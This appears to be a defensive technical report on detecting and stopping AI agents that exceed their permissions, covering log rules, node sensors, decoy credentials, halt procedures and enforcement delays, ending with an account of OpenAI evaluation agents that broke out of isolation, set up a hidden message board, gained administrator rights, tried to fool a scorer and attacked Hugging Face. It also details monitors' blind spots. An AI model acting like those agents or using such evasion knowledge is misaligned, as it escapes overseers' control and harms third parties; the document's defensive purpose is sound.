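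Token requests normally come from the kubelet. If the repair agent's service account requests a token for the "release" account, it is trying to obtain that account's rights, and the audit record names both accounts. Such a request is one of the clearest signs of escalation in a cluster. Some add-on programs request tokens legitimately, so the detection rule needs to exempt known requesters. The rule won't detect an agent that copies an existing token, because copying doesn't generate a token request.

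The creation of a privileged pod suggests an attempt to take over a node, because the pod's containers have nearly the same access to the machine as programs that run directly on it. Elastic also has rules for pods that can observe the node's other processes or open sensitive folders on its disk. An attempt that admission control refuses is just as informative. However, an agent that escapes its container through a kernel flaw doesn't have to create a pod, so the cluster's log may contain nothing about the escape.

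Alerting when an identity assumes a role for the first time can help detect movement between accounts. In an AI-assisted intrusion that Techzine reported in February 2026, the attacker used nineteen AWS identities and tried to assume roles in accounts outside the victim's organization. Ordinary programs rarely need to do that. Within one organization, first-time use is a less reliable signal because every role a new agent assumes is new to it. The alert also won't fire again if the agent later uses the same role for something harmful.

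The last log signal is a credential used from a new location, which suggests that somebody has copied it. Elastic has rules that detect permanent AWS keys used from a new network address and temporary credentials used from several addresses. Another rule detects the first time an identity calls GetCallerIdentity, which returns the identity that a credential belongs to. A program with a fixed role rarely needs this call, but an agent that has just found a key often does. The location rules miss cases where an agent uses a credential in the same place it found it, as happened at PocketOS.

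### Sensors on the node

A sensor on a node can observe which files programs open, which programs they start and where they connect, including inside pods. On Linux, it can do this through eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs in the kernel.

Elastic recommends keeping a few host signals on even for approved agents. One is a web server or data-processing program that starts a shell or a download tool, which often means someone has hijacked it. Another is a program that collects credentials from files or from its environment. A third is a connection to an unusual address, especially if the program has just encoded or split up data. These signals cover the part of an intrusion before any request reaches the control plane. Elastic advises pairing them with log rules that detect the use of whatever the agent collected.

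The same rule can be useful on one pod and useless on another. A shell on the checkout service's pod is a reason to investigate, but the repair agent runs shell commands all day, so the same alarm would go off constantly on its pod. For the repair agent, the team could instead watch for connections to the cloud metadata service, which the agent never needs.

A sensor records activity only on the machines it covers. If the agent copies an AWS key and uses it from a server elsewhere, the sensor on the original node won't record that use. A program that gains full control of the node may also be able to switch the sensor off. The team should send the sensor's records to another machine immediately and treat any unexpected gap in them as an alarm.

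Behavior doesn't show whether somebody authorized it. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved agents on company computers, compares an agent with an ordinary program that runs the same script, uses the same shell and connects in the same pattern, but to a different remote service. A detector that uses only behavior has to flag both or neither, and the paper concludes that authorization is a matter of identity and policy.

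### Placing and watching decoys

*Koney* (Kahlhofer, Golinelli and Rass, 2025) describes software of the same name that sets traps in Kubernetes, each consisting of a decoy and something that monitors it. The operator specifies the decoy's contents, its location and the pods that should contain it. Koney can write the decoy file directly into a running container, or store the contents as a Kubernetes secret and attach that to the pods, which requires Kubernetes to recreate them. Koney then configures a kernel sensor to watch the file. When a program opens the file, the sensor notifies Koney, which identifies the trap and writes an alert to a log. The team still needs a system that reads this log and pages someone.

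A decoy cloud credential needs no sensor on the node. The team can create an AWS identity with no permissions and leave its key where an intruder might look. Almost every management request made with that key fails, but CloudTrail records the attempt no matter where it came from. A decoy file in a storage bucket takes more work because CloudTrail logs reads of stored files only if the team turns on data events for that bucket.

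The team also has to decide whether reading a decoy should raise an alarm, or only using it. The repair agent reads build logs as part of its job, so if the team hides a fake key in one, an alarm on reading would go off during routine repairs, while an alarm on use would not. A decoy secret in the production namespace can raise an alarm on the first read, because the agent should never read it.

*Deception and the OpenAI / Hugging Face agentic breach* (Cox, 2026) suggests giving each pod a different decoy credential, so that an alert shows which pod the agent got into. Another decoy on the node, readable only by its administrator, would show that the agent had gone from a container to full control of the machine. Cox co-founded Tracebit, which sells decoys, but he also quotes a recommendation for them from OpenAI's talk about the July intrusion.

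The three kinds of tripwire cover different steps:

| What the agent does | Audit-log rules | Node sensors | Decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches its own pod for credentials | Nothing | The files it opens | An alarm if it opens a monitored decoy |
| Reads secrets through the control plane | Each request and refusal | A connection to the control plane | An alarm if one of the secrets is a decoy |
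| Escapes a container through a kernel flaw | Nothing until it uses a credential from the node | Often the activity that follows | An alarm if it uses a decoy from the node |
| Uses a copied AWS key on another machine | The requests, under the key owner's identity | Nothing | An alarm only if the key is a decoy |
| Logs in to a database with a found password | Nothing, unless the team also collects the database's log | A connection to the database | An alarm only if the password is a decoy |
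| Restarts forty services it may restart | Forty permitted requests | Little that looks unusual | Nothing |

### How a declared scope sharpens detection

Most of these rules rely on past activity to define what is normal. A declared task scope replaces much of that guesswork. For the checkout repair, the scope lets the agent read anything in staging, read the stored configurations and update one deployment. If the agent tries to update the "sessions" deployment, its standing role may well allow it, and the request looks normal. But the update is outside the task scope, so even a single attempt is informative.

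How far an attempt falls outside the agent's scope helps determine how urgent it is. An attempt to access "sessions" is outside the task but within the agent's general job, and may only mean that the fault is there. An attempt to read the customer-data bucket exceeds the permission ceiling and can't be explained as part of diagnosing checkout.

To compare an agent's requests with the scope of its task, the detection system has to identify which task each request belongs to. The control plane doesn't receive that information, so a trusted service should start a separate session for each task and label it with the task's identifier. If the agent handles five repairs in one session, the system can only compare its requests with all five scopes combined.

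Rapid7's *What Happened Between OpenAI and Hugging Face?* (2026) advises security teams to look for data-processing jobs that reach systems they have no reason to touch. Those systems are fairly easy to specify for a job that reads one file and writes another, but much harder for an agent that diagnoses problems.

In *AgentShield*, Rassul and Rashid (2026) tested something close to a declared scope on simulated office assistants. They gave each assistant three fake tools, planted five fake credentials and listed approved values, such as the bank accounts it could send money to. They then attacked each of four models 512 times with instructions hidden in emails and other data. GPT-4o-mini obeyed the hidden instructions in 129 attacks, and the system detected 117 of them. Across all the attacks on that model, the lists of approved values raised 120 alarms and the fake tools raised 15. The fake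 credentials raised none in the standard tests because the assistants never opened the files that contained them.

The system raised no false alarms in 485 runs of ordinary tasks. This result depends on complete lists, which are easier to write for a simulated bank than for a staging environment where any component might be at fault.

### Why honest agents set off alarms

The repair agent is supposed to explore. If checkout can't start because a shared component is down, a careful agent will try to inspect that component, which the team may have left outside the agent's scope by mistake. The resulting access denials look much like those caused by an intruder's first steps.

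*When AI agents look like attackers* (2026), by the security company Sophos, examines one week of alerts that coding agents set off on ordinary Windows computers in June 2026. By number of machines affected, 56.2% of the blocked activity fell under rules about credential access. Much of that came from a popular add-on that decrypts browser login data so that the agent can operate a browser. In another case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download the Python installer from its official site. When Sophos' software blocked the method, the agent tried several variations over the next ten minutes and then switched to another download tool, which the software also blocked.

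Sophos points out that changing methods after a block used to be a good way to tell a human attacker from a simple script, but legitimate agents now do this routinely. The company doesn't dismiss the alerts these agents trigger, because decrypting stored logins is risky whoever does it. It expects to adjust some rules and leave others in place.

A team can reduce false alarms by giving its agents an easy way to ask for more access. If the repair agent can request permission to read a component outside its scope and usually gets an answer within a minute, it has less reason to try components at random, and an attempt that bypasses the request process becomes more suspicious. The team should also review the agent's scope after each false alarm, because people will soon ignore an alarm that goes off every time the sessions service fails.

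### The base-rate problem

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when what it looks for is rare. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are out of bounds. A detector that catches 99% of those ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would raise about 10 real alarms and 1,000 false ones a day, so roughly 1% of its alarms would be real.

In general, if *b* is the share of actions that are out of bounds, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

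*db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Even if the detector caught all ten, the share of real alarms would still be about 1%. To make half of the alarms real, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about one in 100,000, a hundredth of its original value. At the original rate, if each alarm takes five minutes to check, checking a day's alarms takes about 84 hours.

The company would have fewer alerts to check if it grouped alarms by session. Suppose the million actions come from 10,000 sessions of 100 actions each, and one session contains all ten bad ones. If false alarms occur at random, only one or two ordinary sessions will have three or more alarms, while the bad session will have about ten. A rule that alerts someone at the third alarm in a session would therefore leave two or three sessions a day to check. The true number would be higher because false alarms cluster in practice.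 An agent doing legitimate work can set off a dozen in a row when it is stuck on a difficult fault. The rule also delays the warning, and it misses an agent that needs only one forbidden action, such as deleting a volume.

Requiring two kinds of evidence has a similar effect. The company might wait until a node sensor records an unusual read of a credential file and CloudTrail then shows a new role in use. If each signal had a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and the two were unrelated, both would be false alarms on about one in a million actions. The actual rate would be higher, because a confused agent can cause both.

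Language models can help sort the alarms, but they also raise false ones. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) found that models often flagged harmless activity as a possible attack, apparently because they were very sensitive to odd names and high volumes of activity. Agents produce a lot of both. When the models correctly identified an attack, their explanations were fairly accurate, so they may be more useful for explaining an incident than for deciding whether one has occurred.

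Rassul and Rashid found no false alarms in 485 ordinary runs, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.79% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a company that runs 10,000 tasks a day would get 79 false alarms a day.

### The chance of touching a decoy

Decoys can avoid most of the base-rate problem because legitimate work should almost never involve them. The question is whether an agent that oversteps will touch one. Suppose it finds 20 credentials, 4 of which are decoys, and tries 5 different ones at random. The chance that it touches at least one decoy is

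1 − (16/20 × 15/19 × 14/18 × 13/17 × 12/16) ≈ 0.72

or about 72%. Each fraction is the chance that the next credential is real, given that all the earlier ones were. If the team added four more decoys to the same 16 real credentials, the chance would rise to about 90%.

The agent may do harm before it touches a decoy. If it keeps trying credentials in random order, it reaches the first of the four decoys on about the fourth attempt on average, after using about three real ones. An agent that tries only one credential has a 20% chance of picking a decoy. PocketOS's agent was probably closer to this case, since it stopped searching when it found a token that worked.

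The calculation assumes that decoys look real. If the agent can tell that two of the four are fake and skips them, its chance of touching a decoy falls to about 49%. A decoy therefore needs a believable name, format and location. *PHANTOM* (2026) describes a system that generates decoy credentials from details of the organization, because a fake that doesn't match its surroundings is easier to spot. The calculation also assumes that the agent chooses at random, which is doubtful. An agent trying to delete a volume at Railway will look for something labeled "Railway", so four decoys for other services won't help.

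### Experiments with AI agents

*Hacking the Hackers* (2026) summarizes a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton of the security company Horizon3.ai. They gave 21 models 174 samples of what an intruder might find, such as file listings and server responses, and had them choose what to attack. Each sample could contain harmless items, real weaknesses and traps. The models chose to attack traps in 78.5% of encounters, compared with 37% for 47 human security testers in an earlier study. When a model mentioned in its reasoning that something might be a trap, it still chose to attack it 73.4% of the time.

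These percentages come from a questionnaire, where choosing a trap has no consequences, so a cautious agent in a live system might behave differently. The study also found that decoys reduced human testers' attacks on real weaknesses by 22%, but did not clearly reduce attacks by the models, which attacked both the decoys and the real targets.

In June 2026, Tracebit had ten models try to gain administrator rights in a real AWS account from a low-privileged start. It scored 599 of the 951 runs. Among the agents that gained administrator rights, Tracebit reports that 95.9% touched a decoy before their first critical action and that the median time to the first touch was under two minutes. Brucato (2026), in *Webinar*, gives an average time to administrator rights of 14 minutes and a median warning of 8 minutes before the first critical action. If those 8 minutes are counted from the touch,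 CloudTrail's usual delay would take up more than half of them.

Just telling the models that there might be decoys cut the rate of full compromise from 20% to 3%. The warning seems to have made them more careful or quicker to give up, even without any particular decoy to avoid.

*Cloak, Honey, Trap*, by Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, proposes traps that exploit weaknesses specific to language models. Tracebit's later *Context Bombs* (2026) tests a decoy secret containing text meant to trigger safety refusals in the model that reads it. Across 152 runs with five models in a cloud account of about 300 resources, the share of runs that gained administrator rights was 57% without the decoy and 5% with it. Every agent that completed an attack with the decoy present set off its alarm.

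Tracebit has a commercial interest in these results. A bigger limitation in applying them to a repair agent is that the models' July instructions were to explore the whole account and do as much as possible short of destroying anything. An agent that explores everything is likely to find a decoy, but an honest agent that oversteps to finish one repair may open just two or three files and miss the decoys.

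Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested where a decoy has to be placed. The target was a small simulated records service with a debug page that leaked a real key. In the first test, the decoys were a fake backup file and an old interface, placed away from the leak. A model with 9.7 billion parameters ignored them, took the real key and exported the records in six requests. The test had only one run for each of two versions of the decoys, but it led Ghifiardi to put the decoy where the leak had been.

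The next test ran a 4-billion-parameter model 20 times under each of three conditions. A gateway in front of the service cut off any client that used the planted key.

| Debug page | Runs in which the agent exported records | Runs in which the gateway cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Returns a decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

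Removing the leak prevented exports, and the decoy prevented no more. But the decoy identified the agent in nearly every run, which removing the page could not do. The models were small and had been told where to look, so the 19 out of 20 result is probably a best case.

Ghifiardi also ran groups of attacking agents alongside one legitimate agent. In one trial, the legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it opened the debug page, used the key it found there instead, and lost its access. This weakens the argument that only intruders touch decoys. Tracebit reports a similar problem with coding agents that hold real cloud credentials and read everything they can reach. Its product now labels alerts from approved agents and teaches those agents to avoid decoys. This reduces false alarms but makes decoys much weaker tripwires for those agents.

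Tracebit's most recent study, from October, covered 773 runs with seven models. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) describes nine additional forms of deception, including very slow services and a fake security report that labels real targets as decoys. Agents reached at least one of their objectives in 13 of 70 runs with all nine in place, compared with 70 of 71 runs when the account contained only ordinary decoys, which can raise an alarm but can't block anything. One model, Astra, accounted for 8 of the 13 successful runs. Some agents recognized the decoys, and Tracebit found more capable models harder to deceive.

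## Stopping an agent when an alarm fires

A decoy or a log rule can warn a team that an agent has overstepped, but the team still has to stop it. Ending the agent's process usually isn't enough to fully stop it, because much of its ability to act can exist outside the process.

### What outlasts the process

Suppose a planted instruction has hijacked the repair agent, and an engineer deletes its pod. If a deployment manages that pod, Kubernetes starts a replacement, which may pick up the same task and read the same log. The agent may also have copied credentials that still work, started sub-agents in other pods, created accounts, or set up scheduled jobs that run without it.

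An agent can leave such things behind without bad intent. If the repair agent creates a job that retries a failed deployment every ten minutes, the job will keep retrying after the agent is stopped.

Intruders who use AI tools also gain new routes of access as they go. *Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes a campaign by one operator against more than a dozen organizations in October and November 2026. In one victim's cluster, the operator used a stolen service-account token from an application pod. The account could create privileged pods, and the operator used one to collect every service-account token on the node. One of those tokens led to administrator rights over the cluster. The operator had also entered the victim's cloud environment through its build pipeline. Shutting down the application pod would not have closed either route.

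Blocking one identity doesn't stop an attacker who has others. In the November 2025 intrusion that Techzine reported, the attacker had 19. Deactivating a compromised user's key also doesn't end some of the sessions created with it, so CrowdStrike's *How Adversaries Can Persist with AWS User Federation* advises responders to attach a deny-all policy to the user.

### A halt procedure for the repair agent

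The steps below go from the quickest and most reversible to the slowest and most disruptive.

1. Block new actions. The team disables the agent's connectors in the credential broker, removes its service account from the AWS role's trust policy, and deletes the bindings that give it rights in the cluster. This can leave a repair half finished, with the service in a worse state than before.
2. Deny its current sessions. The team cuts off every AWS session the agent has opened, in its own role and in any other role it assumed. Anything else that uses those roles stops too, and AWS warns that people can lose unsaved work.
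3. Isolate its pod from the network. Programs that depend on the pod lose their connection to it, and monitoring software inside the pod can no longer send its records out.
4. Preserve evidence. Someone copies the pod's files and memory, the agent's transcript and the relevant logs to a separate account. This delays the clean-up, and the copies may contain passwords, so they need protection as well.
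5. Remove what the agent created, including accounts, keys, pods and scheduled jobs. This can undo a legitimate repair or delete something that a service has come to rely on.
6. Rotate what it could read, which means replacing every password, key and token within its reach. Programs that still use an old one fail until somebody updates them.

An administrator closes the trust policy before denying the sessions so that the agent can't open new ones. For people who log in through IAM Identity Center, AWS's login service for staff, the administrator ends the session before disabling the user. According to AWS's *Revoke user access*, an administrator can't end a session from the console after disabling the user. A company that lets agents borrow engineers' logins needs a separate procedure for stopping those agents.

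Adding a network policy that allows nothing doesn't isolate a pod if an older policy still allows its traffic, because Kubernetes network policies, like Kubernetes roles, only add permissions. The team has to take the pod out of the older policy, usually by changing the pod's labels. If the deployment identifies its pods by the same labels, Kubernetes then starts a replacement agent, so the team must also set the deployment's number of copies to zero.

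Keeping the pod for evidence also keeps its Kubernetes tokens valid. With the bindings gone, though, a copied token would have only the rights that every service account has. If the logs show somebody using the token elsewhere, the team should delete the pod immediately, even though that destroys whatever was in its memory.

To find what the agent created, an investigator lists everything made by the identities it used, then everything made by any new identities on that list, and repeats until the list stops growing. McCarthy and Ramati's operator made this easier because the attack tool put "pentest" in the names of its pods. Intruders can't be relied on to mark what they create, but a company can make its own agent do so with an admission rule that rejects any object the agent creates without a certain label. Disabling an account or suspending a job before deleting it is safer, in case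 a service needs it.

Rotation has to cover every credential the agent could read, because default AWS logs don't record which stored files it did read. If the agent took control of a node, that includes every token and secret on the node. Rotation comes after removing any jobs the agent left behind, because a leftover job could read the new credentials too.

The denials must stay in place afterwards, because a session that hasn't expired works again once its denial is lifted. AWS tells customers with a compromised user to wait until the denial has reached every region, check CloudTrail for unexpected activity, and rotate the credentials. They should lift the denial of older sessions only after 36 hours, the longest lifetime of any temporary AWS credential.

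### The timing condition

A halt prevents a harm only if

detection time + decision time + enforcement time < time to harm

All of these times start at the first action that could set off an alarm. Detection includes log delivery, and enforcement includes the time a denial takes to spread through the provider's systems. Cloud providers document some of these delays, and outside researchers have measured others.

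| Stage | Delay |
|---|---|
| Delivery of CloudTrail logs on AWS | About 5 minutes on average, not guaranteed |
| Activity logs on Azure, Microsoft's cloud | 3 to 20 minutes |
| Policy change on AWS | A few minutes |
| Policy change on Google Cloud | Typically 2 minutes, potentially 7 or longer |
| Change to a group on Google Cloud | Typically several minutes, potentially hours |
| Deletion of an older Google API key | Up to 23 minutes |
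| Deletion of a Google service-account key | About 5 seconds |
| Deletion of a key on AWS | About 4 seconds |

The figures for logs and policies come from AWS, Microsoft and Google Cloud documentation. The security company Aikido measured the 23 minutes by sending requests with a deleted key. Daily Security Review's *Deleted Google API Keys Stay Active for Up to 23 Minutes* reports the figure for service-account keys. Hackread's *Deleted Google API Keys Remain Active up to 23 Minutes, Study Finds* reports the AWS figure, which the researcher Eduard Agavriloae had measured a year earlier.

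If an alarm relies on delivered CloudTrail files and triggers an immediate automatic denial, the halt takes about 8 minutes, with 5 for delivery and 3 for the policy to spread. If a person needs 15 minutes to notice the alert and decide, the halt takes about 23 minutes. The 4-second measurement suggests that AWS often spreads changes much faster than its documentation allows for, but a plan should be based on the slow cases. It should also allow for log files that take longer than the 5-minute average to arrive.

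Most of the avoidable delay is in detection. Tracebit reports that its systems process an event within seconds of receiving it, and that most of the wait is for CloudTrail to deliver its files. AWS offers other ways to receive the same events, and a team's own cluster logs and node sensors don't depend on CloudTrail. Once an alarm fires, disabling a connector in the broker is quicker than waiting for a policy to propagate.

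People are harder to speed up. AWS's *Building AI defenses at scale* says an AI system cut its engineers' average time analyzing security logs from six hours to seven minutes. Adding seven minutes would still nearly double the 8-minute halt.

The team can also increase the time before an agent's actions cause harm. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions does this, and so do narrow permissions, because the team has more time to stop an agent that needs five steps to reach production than one that needs a single step.

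### Bursts and long campaigns

The intrusion that Elastic recorded on AWS lasted 16 days and involved eight identities in four accounts, but one burst of 56 calls to AWS took only 141 milliseconds. The attacker used CyberStrikeAI, one of several frameworks for running AI agents in attacks.

Other cases fall between these extremes. In the November 2025 intrusion, the attacker went from first access to administrator rights in 8 minutes (Brucato and Clark, 2026, *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*). On December 3, 2026, AWS published a case in which an intruder entered one of its decoy servers and tested the planted credentials within ten seconds. The intruder then carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, including setting up scheduled jobs (Faisal, 2026, *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes*). AWS has only moderate confidence that the intruder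 was an AI agent rather than a carefully written script. In a cloud intrusion described in *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* (Muncaster, 2026), AI helped one attacker do weeks of work in 72 hours.

The table compares these cases with the two halts above. It assumes that the first action raises the alarm and that the harm comes at the end, which favors the defenders.

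| Event | Duration | Automatic halt, 8 minutes | Halt after review, 23 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst in the Elastic case | 0.141 seconds | Too late | Too late |
| Volume deletion at PocketOS | 9 seconds | Too late | Too late |
| First access to administrator rights, November 2025 | 8 minutes | Too close to call | Too late |
| 94 actions on the AWS decoy | 12.7 minutes | Stops roughly the last 35 actions | Too late |
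| Intrusion reported by Muncaster | 72 hours | In time | In time |
| Whole Elastic case | 16 days | In time | In time |

An alarm that depends on logs cannot interrupt a 141-millisecond burst of calls. Even if detection were instant, a 4-second enforcement delay would let an attacker make about 1,600 more calls at that rate. Only a check made before each call can stop a burst. Ordinary permissions are one such check, and a broker can add others, such as a limit on calls per second. With a limit of 20, the broker would have forwarded the first 20 calls of the burst and held back the other 36.

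The location of a check also affects how much it can examine. A model can't write 56 tool calls in 141 milliseconds, so the burst almost certainly came from a script. A check on the model's tool calls would have examined only the call that ran the script, whereas a check at the broker or the control plane would have examined all 56 requests. Amazon has added policy checks to its AgentCore service. According to S&P Global (2026), they run outside the agent in near real time.

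Alarms are useful for catching harm that builds up from permitted steps, which checks on single calls miss. The campaign lasted sixteen days, so even a halt that took hours could have cut most of it short. The time available to prevent harm may be shorter than the intrusion, though, because the worst harm may come on the first day. Halting only the first identity would also have let the attacker continue with the others.

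### Halt, pause or alert

An alarm that only sends an alert causes little disruption when it is false, but the agent keeps working until somebody reads the alert. An automatic halt stops the agent without waiting for a person, but every false alarm then interrupts real work. A pause is a compromise. The broker holds the agent's requests until a person approves or rejects them, so the agent can't do more harm while the person decides, even if the decision takes 15 minutes.

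Pausing an agent works only if the pause also stops everything the agent has started. If the host only stops executing the model's tool calls, the agent's sub-agents and any scripts it started earlier keep running. The agent's plan also goes out of date during a long pause. If an engineer fixes the checkout service by hand during the wait and then approves the held request, the agent may overwrite the fix, so it should reread the current state before continuing.

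A simple calculation helps with the choice between an automatic halt and an alert. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is real, *L* the harm that a halt would still prevent, and *F* the cost of a false stop. Halting automatically is worthwhile on average when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *L*)

If a false stop wastes two hours of work and a real incident would waste 200, the threshold is about 1%. If the agent can only damage a staging service that takes ten hours to rebuild, the threshold rises to about 17%. A halt that usually comes too late prevents little damage, so *L* is small and the threshold is high. In practice these figures are rough guesses, but when the threshold is near 1%, even an alarm that is usually false can justify automatically halting an agent that can reach production.

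Half-finished changes are often the largest part of *F*. If the repair agent shuts down checkout's broken copies and is halted before it starts new ones, no copies are left running. The team can avoid this by having the agent make a single update to the deployment, which Kubernetes then carries out gradually even if the agent has been stopped. For changes that are hard to reverse, such as reorganizing a database, it may be better to let the current action finish and stop the agent before the next one, unless the current action raised the alarm.

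The halt procedure can be partly automatic. Software can block actions, deny sessions and isolate the pod within seconds, and people can reverse each of these steps later. Removing what the agent created and rotating passwords are more disruptive and harder to undo, so they should normally wait for a person.

### Graded responses, and what happens when nobody answers

The further an action falls outside the agent's scope, the stronger the response should be.

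| What the repair agent does | Response |
|---|---|
| Has one read refused in staging | Record it |
| Tries to update the sessions service during the checkout repair | Refuse, and offer to ask an engineer for a wider scope |
| Has ten requests refused across several namespaces in a minute | Hold all its requests and page an engineer |
| Uses a decoy credential, requests a token for "release" or tries to read customer data | Halt automatically, then page an engineer |

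The team can likewise match the scope of the denial to what the agent did. If the agent only misread its task, denying one session is enough. If it used a decoy credential, it may have other sessions that nobody has found, so the team should deny all of its sessions.

A pause needs a time limit. If the repair agent triggers one at three in the morning and the engineer on duty doesn't answer within 15 minutes, the safer default is to turn the pause into a halt. Leaving the agent paused would keep its credentials valid, along with any access it has gained outside the broker. Treating silence as approval would be worse, because the protection would be weakest at night, when agents often work without supervision.

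Halting the agent by default prolongs any outage it was repairing. An outsider could also take the agent out of service at will by planting text that leads it to a decoy. A company that halts by default must therefore be able to make urgent repairs without the agent. It could also let agents that work on production keep read access to a few logs during the pause, so that they can continue diagnosing the fault.

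### Keeping the halting system out of reach

An agent should not be able to undo the action that stops it. According to Sonrai Security's *Fighting Eventual Consistency-Based Persistence*, an identity with suitable permissions could detect and reverse a change while it is still spreading through AWS. The rule denying the agent access should therefore be in the organization's policies, where the agent can't change it. These policies don't restrict the organization's management account, so no agent should run there.

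AWS's *Use a Deny policy to revoke active user permissions* describes a policy that an administrator writes in advance without specifying an identity to block. During an incident, the administrator adds the identity and doesn't have to write a policy correctly under pressure.

The halting system should run under its own identities, in an account and a cluster that the agents can't access. It should not treat any input from an agent as an instruction. If it uses a language model to assess alarms, the model will read requests and log entries that the agent wrote, and a hijacked agent could plant instructions in them. The system can let the model strengthen a response, but should not let it cancel an automatic halt.

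The halting system should also have narrow permissions. AWS provides a policy that denies everything, and the company can allow the halting system only to attach that policy to the agents' roles. People with separate logins would remove it. At worst, a faulty or compromised halting system could stop every agent, but it couldn't give any of them new permissions.

Logs need the same separation, because the clean-up depends on them and an agent that can edit them can hide what it created. They should be sent to another account as they are written, and nobody should be able to delete them for a set period. Intruders do interfere with security settings when their permissions allow it. In one case Datadog investigated, an attacker disconnected six AWS services from a customer's organization, including the tool that analyzes access. Datadog couldn't establish the motive, and the change affected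 only new accounts. The halting system should treat any such change as an alarm.

### Drills and probes

Each part of this chain can fail without anyone noticing. If a log collector loses its permissions, the resulting lack of alarms looks the same as a lack of incidents. The security newsletter tl;dr sec summarizes a proposal to run security controls the way software teams run services, with measured reliability targets. The proposal includes injecting artificial events to catch controls that have failed silently.

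For the repair agent, an automated probe could start a test agent every hour, with its own identity and in an empty namespace, and make the test agent use a decoy credential. The probe would check that an alarm fires, that the halting system denies the identity, and that the test agent's next request fails. It would also record when each of these happens, giving the team its own figures for the timing condition. The detection rules must not be able to distinguish the test agent from a real one, or they might treat it differently.

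If *n* probes all succeed, the true failure rate is probably below about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. A month of hourly probes is 720, which puts the limit at about 0.4%. This limit applies only to the route the probe takes. For example, if someone has renamed the repair agent's role, the halting system will keep stopping the test agent but fail to stop the repair agent.

A planned drill covers more. The team picks a quiet hour, lets the real repair agent work on a staged fault, triggers an alarm and runs the whole procedure, including password rotation. It might discover that a second service used one of those passwords, or that the only engineer with the rights to lift the denial is on holiday. Some drills should take place at night without warning, because the team can't learn from documentation how long someone will take to answer. Afterwards, the team should record which services broke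 and fix them before the next drill, because engineers will hesitate to halt the agent if they expect that to take down the release pipeline.

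## The OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

On June 27, 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff caught the company's agents overstepping and decided not to stop them. Two weeks later, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Both companies have since published detailed accounts that show which permissions, credentials and alarms worked and which failed.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI says in its August 26 technical report that it ran the test with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to customers, also took part with reduced safeguards.

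Nobody instructed the agents to attack Hugging Face. They were trying to pass the test, which had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI concludes that they looked for solutions online. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and describe the motive a little differently. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They believed it would check how they had obtained an answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

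### The service that every agent could reach

Each agent ran in its own container, with no direct access to the internet and no permitted way to contact the others. The agents had to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal copy of Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog. The service could reach the internet to fetch packages, and many workloads logged in to it with the same credential.

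In the effective-privilege graph, this connected every agent to the internet and to all the other agents. The isolation between agents failed first, without any attack. On May 12, an agent missing a file it needed left a note in the service asking whether anyone else had it. Other agents found such notes and began to answer them. OpenAI's timeline describes the shared credential as a reader credential, but the agents could also use it to leave files.

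The isolation from the internet failed on May 26, when agents used a flaw in the service to make it send requests to outside sites. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and some cases of forbidden internet access. The people who would lead the incident response in July didn't know how significant this was.

On June 26, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw that let them exchange the shared credential for an administrator's. They created their own administrator accounts and installed extensions that ran their commands on the service. Separate credentials for each workload would have made it easier to cut off one agent, but they probably wouldn't have prevented the attack, because exploiting the flaw required only a valid login.

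### The alert of June 27 and the July clean-up

The next day, a monitoring tool serving as a tripwire detected a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to see which services answer. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

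A test of hacking skills sets off this kind of alarm fairly often, which may be why the activity seemed tolerable. But the responders had also correctly identified that agents were using a service in ways that broke the test's isolation, and the run continued anyway.

The agents kept their administrator access for another week and lost it only because their heavy use of the package service made it unavailable late on July 4. While restoring the service, responders found an administrator account that no employee had created, along with unauthorized repositories and the agents' extensions. The responders took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Over July 5 and 6, they rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable routes and restricted the requests agents could make. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog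 on July 6 and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7.

The clean-up was fairly thorough, but every agent could still reach the rebuilt service, and the service could still reach the internet. Three attempts to contact outside addresses through it failed on July 6. An attempt succeeded at 00:06 UTC on July 8, about 47 hours after the rebuilt service had come online.

Rebuilding the service also erased the agents' messages, but not what the research model had learned. OpenAI had trained that model during the weeks when the message board and the internet route existed, and later found that training had reinforced this kind of behavior. By the evening of July 8, agents had a new message board. METR notes that writing to it took only the minimal permissions needed to install packages, so further narrowing the agents' rights on the service wouldn't have closed it. Closing the board would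 have required the service to keep its users' activity separate, which it wasn't designed to do.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these runs. METR counts roughly 1,200 that used the main board between July 8 and July 13. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some read the board and refused to take part. A few took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Their refusals made little difference while hundreds of other agents continued the attack.

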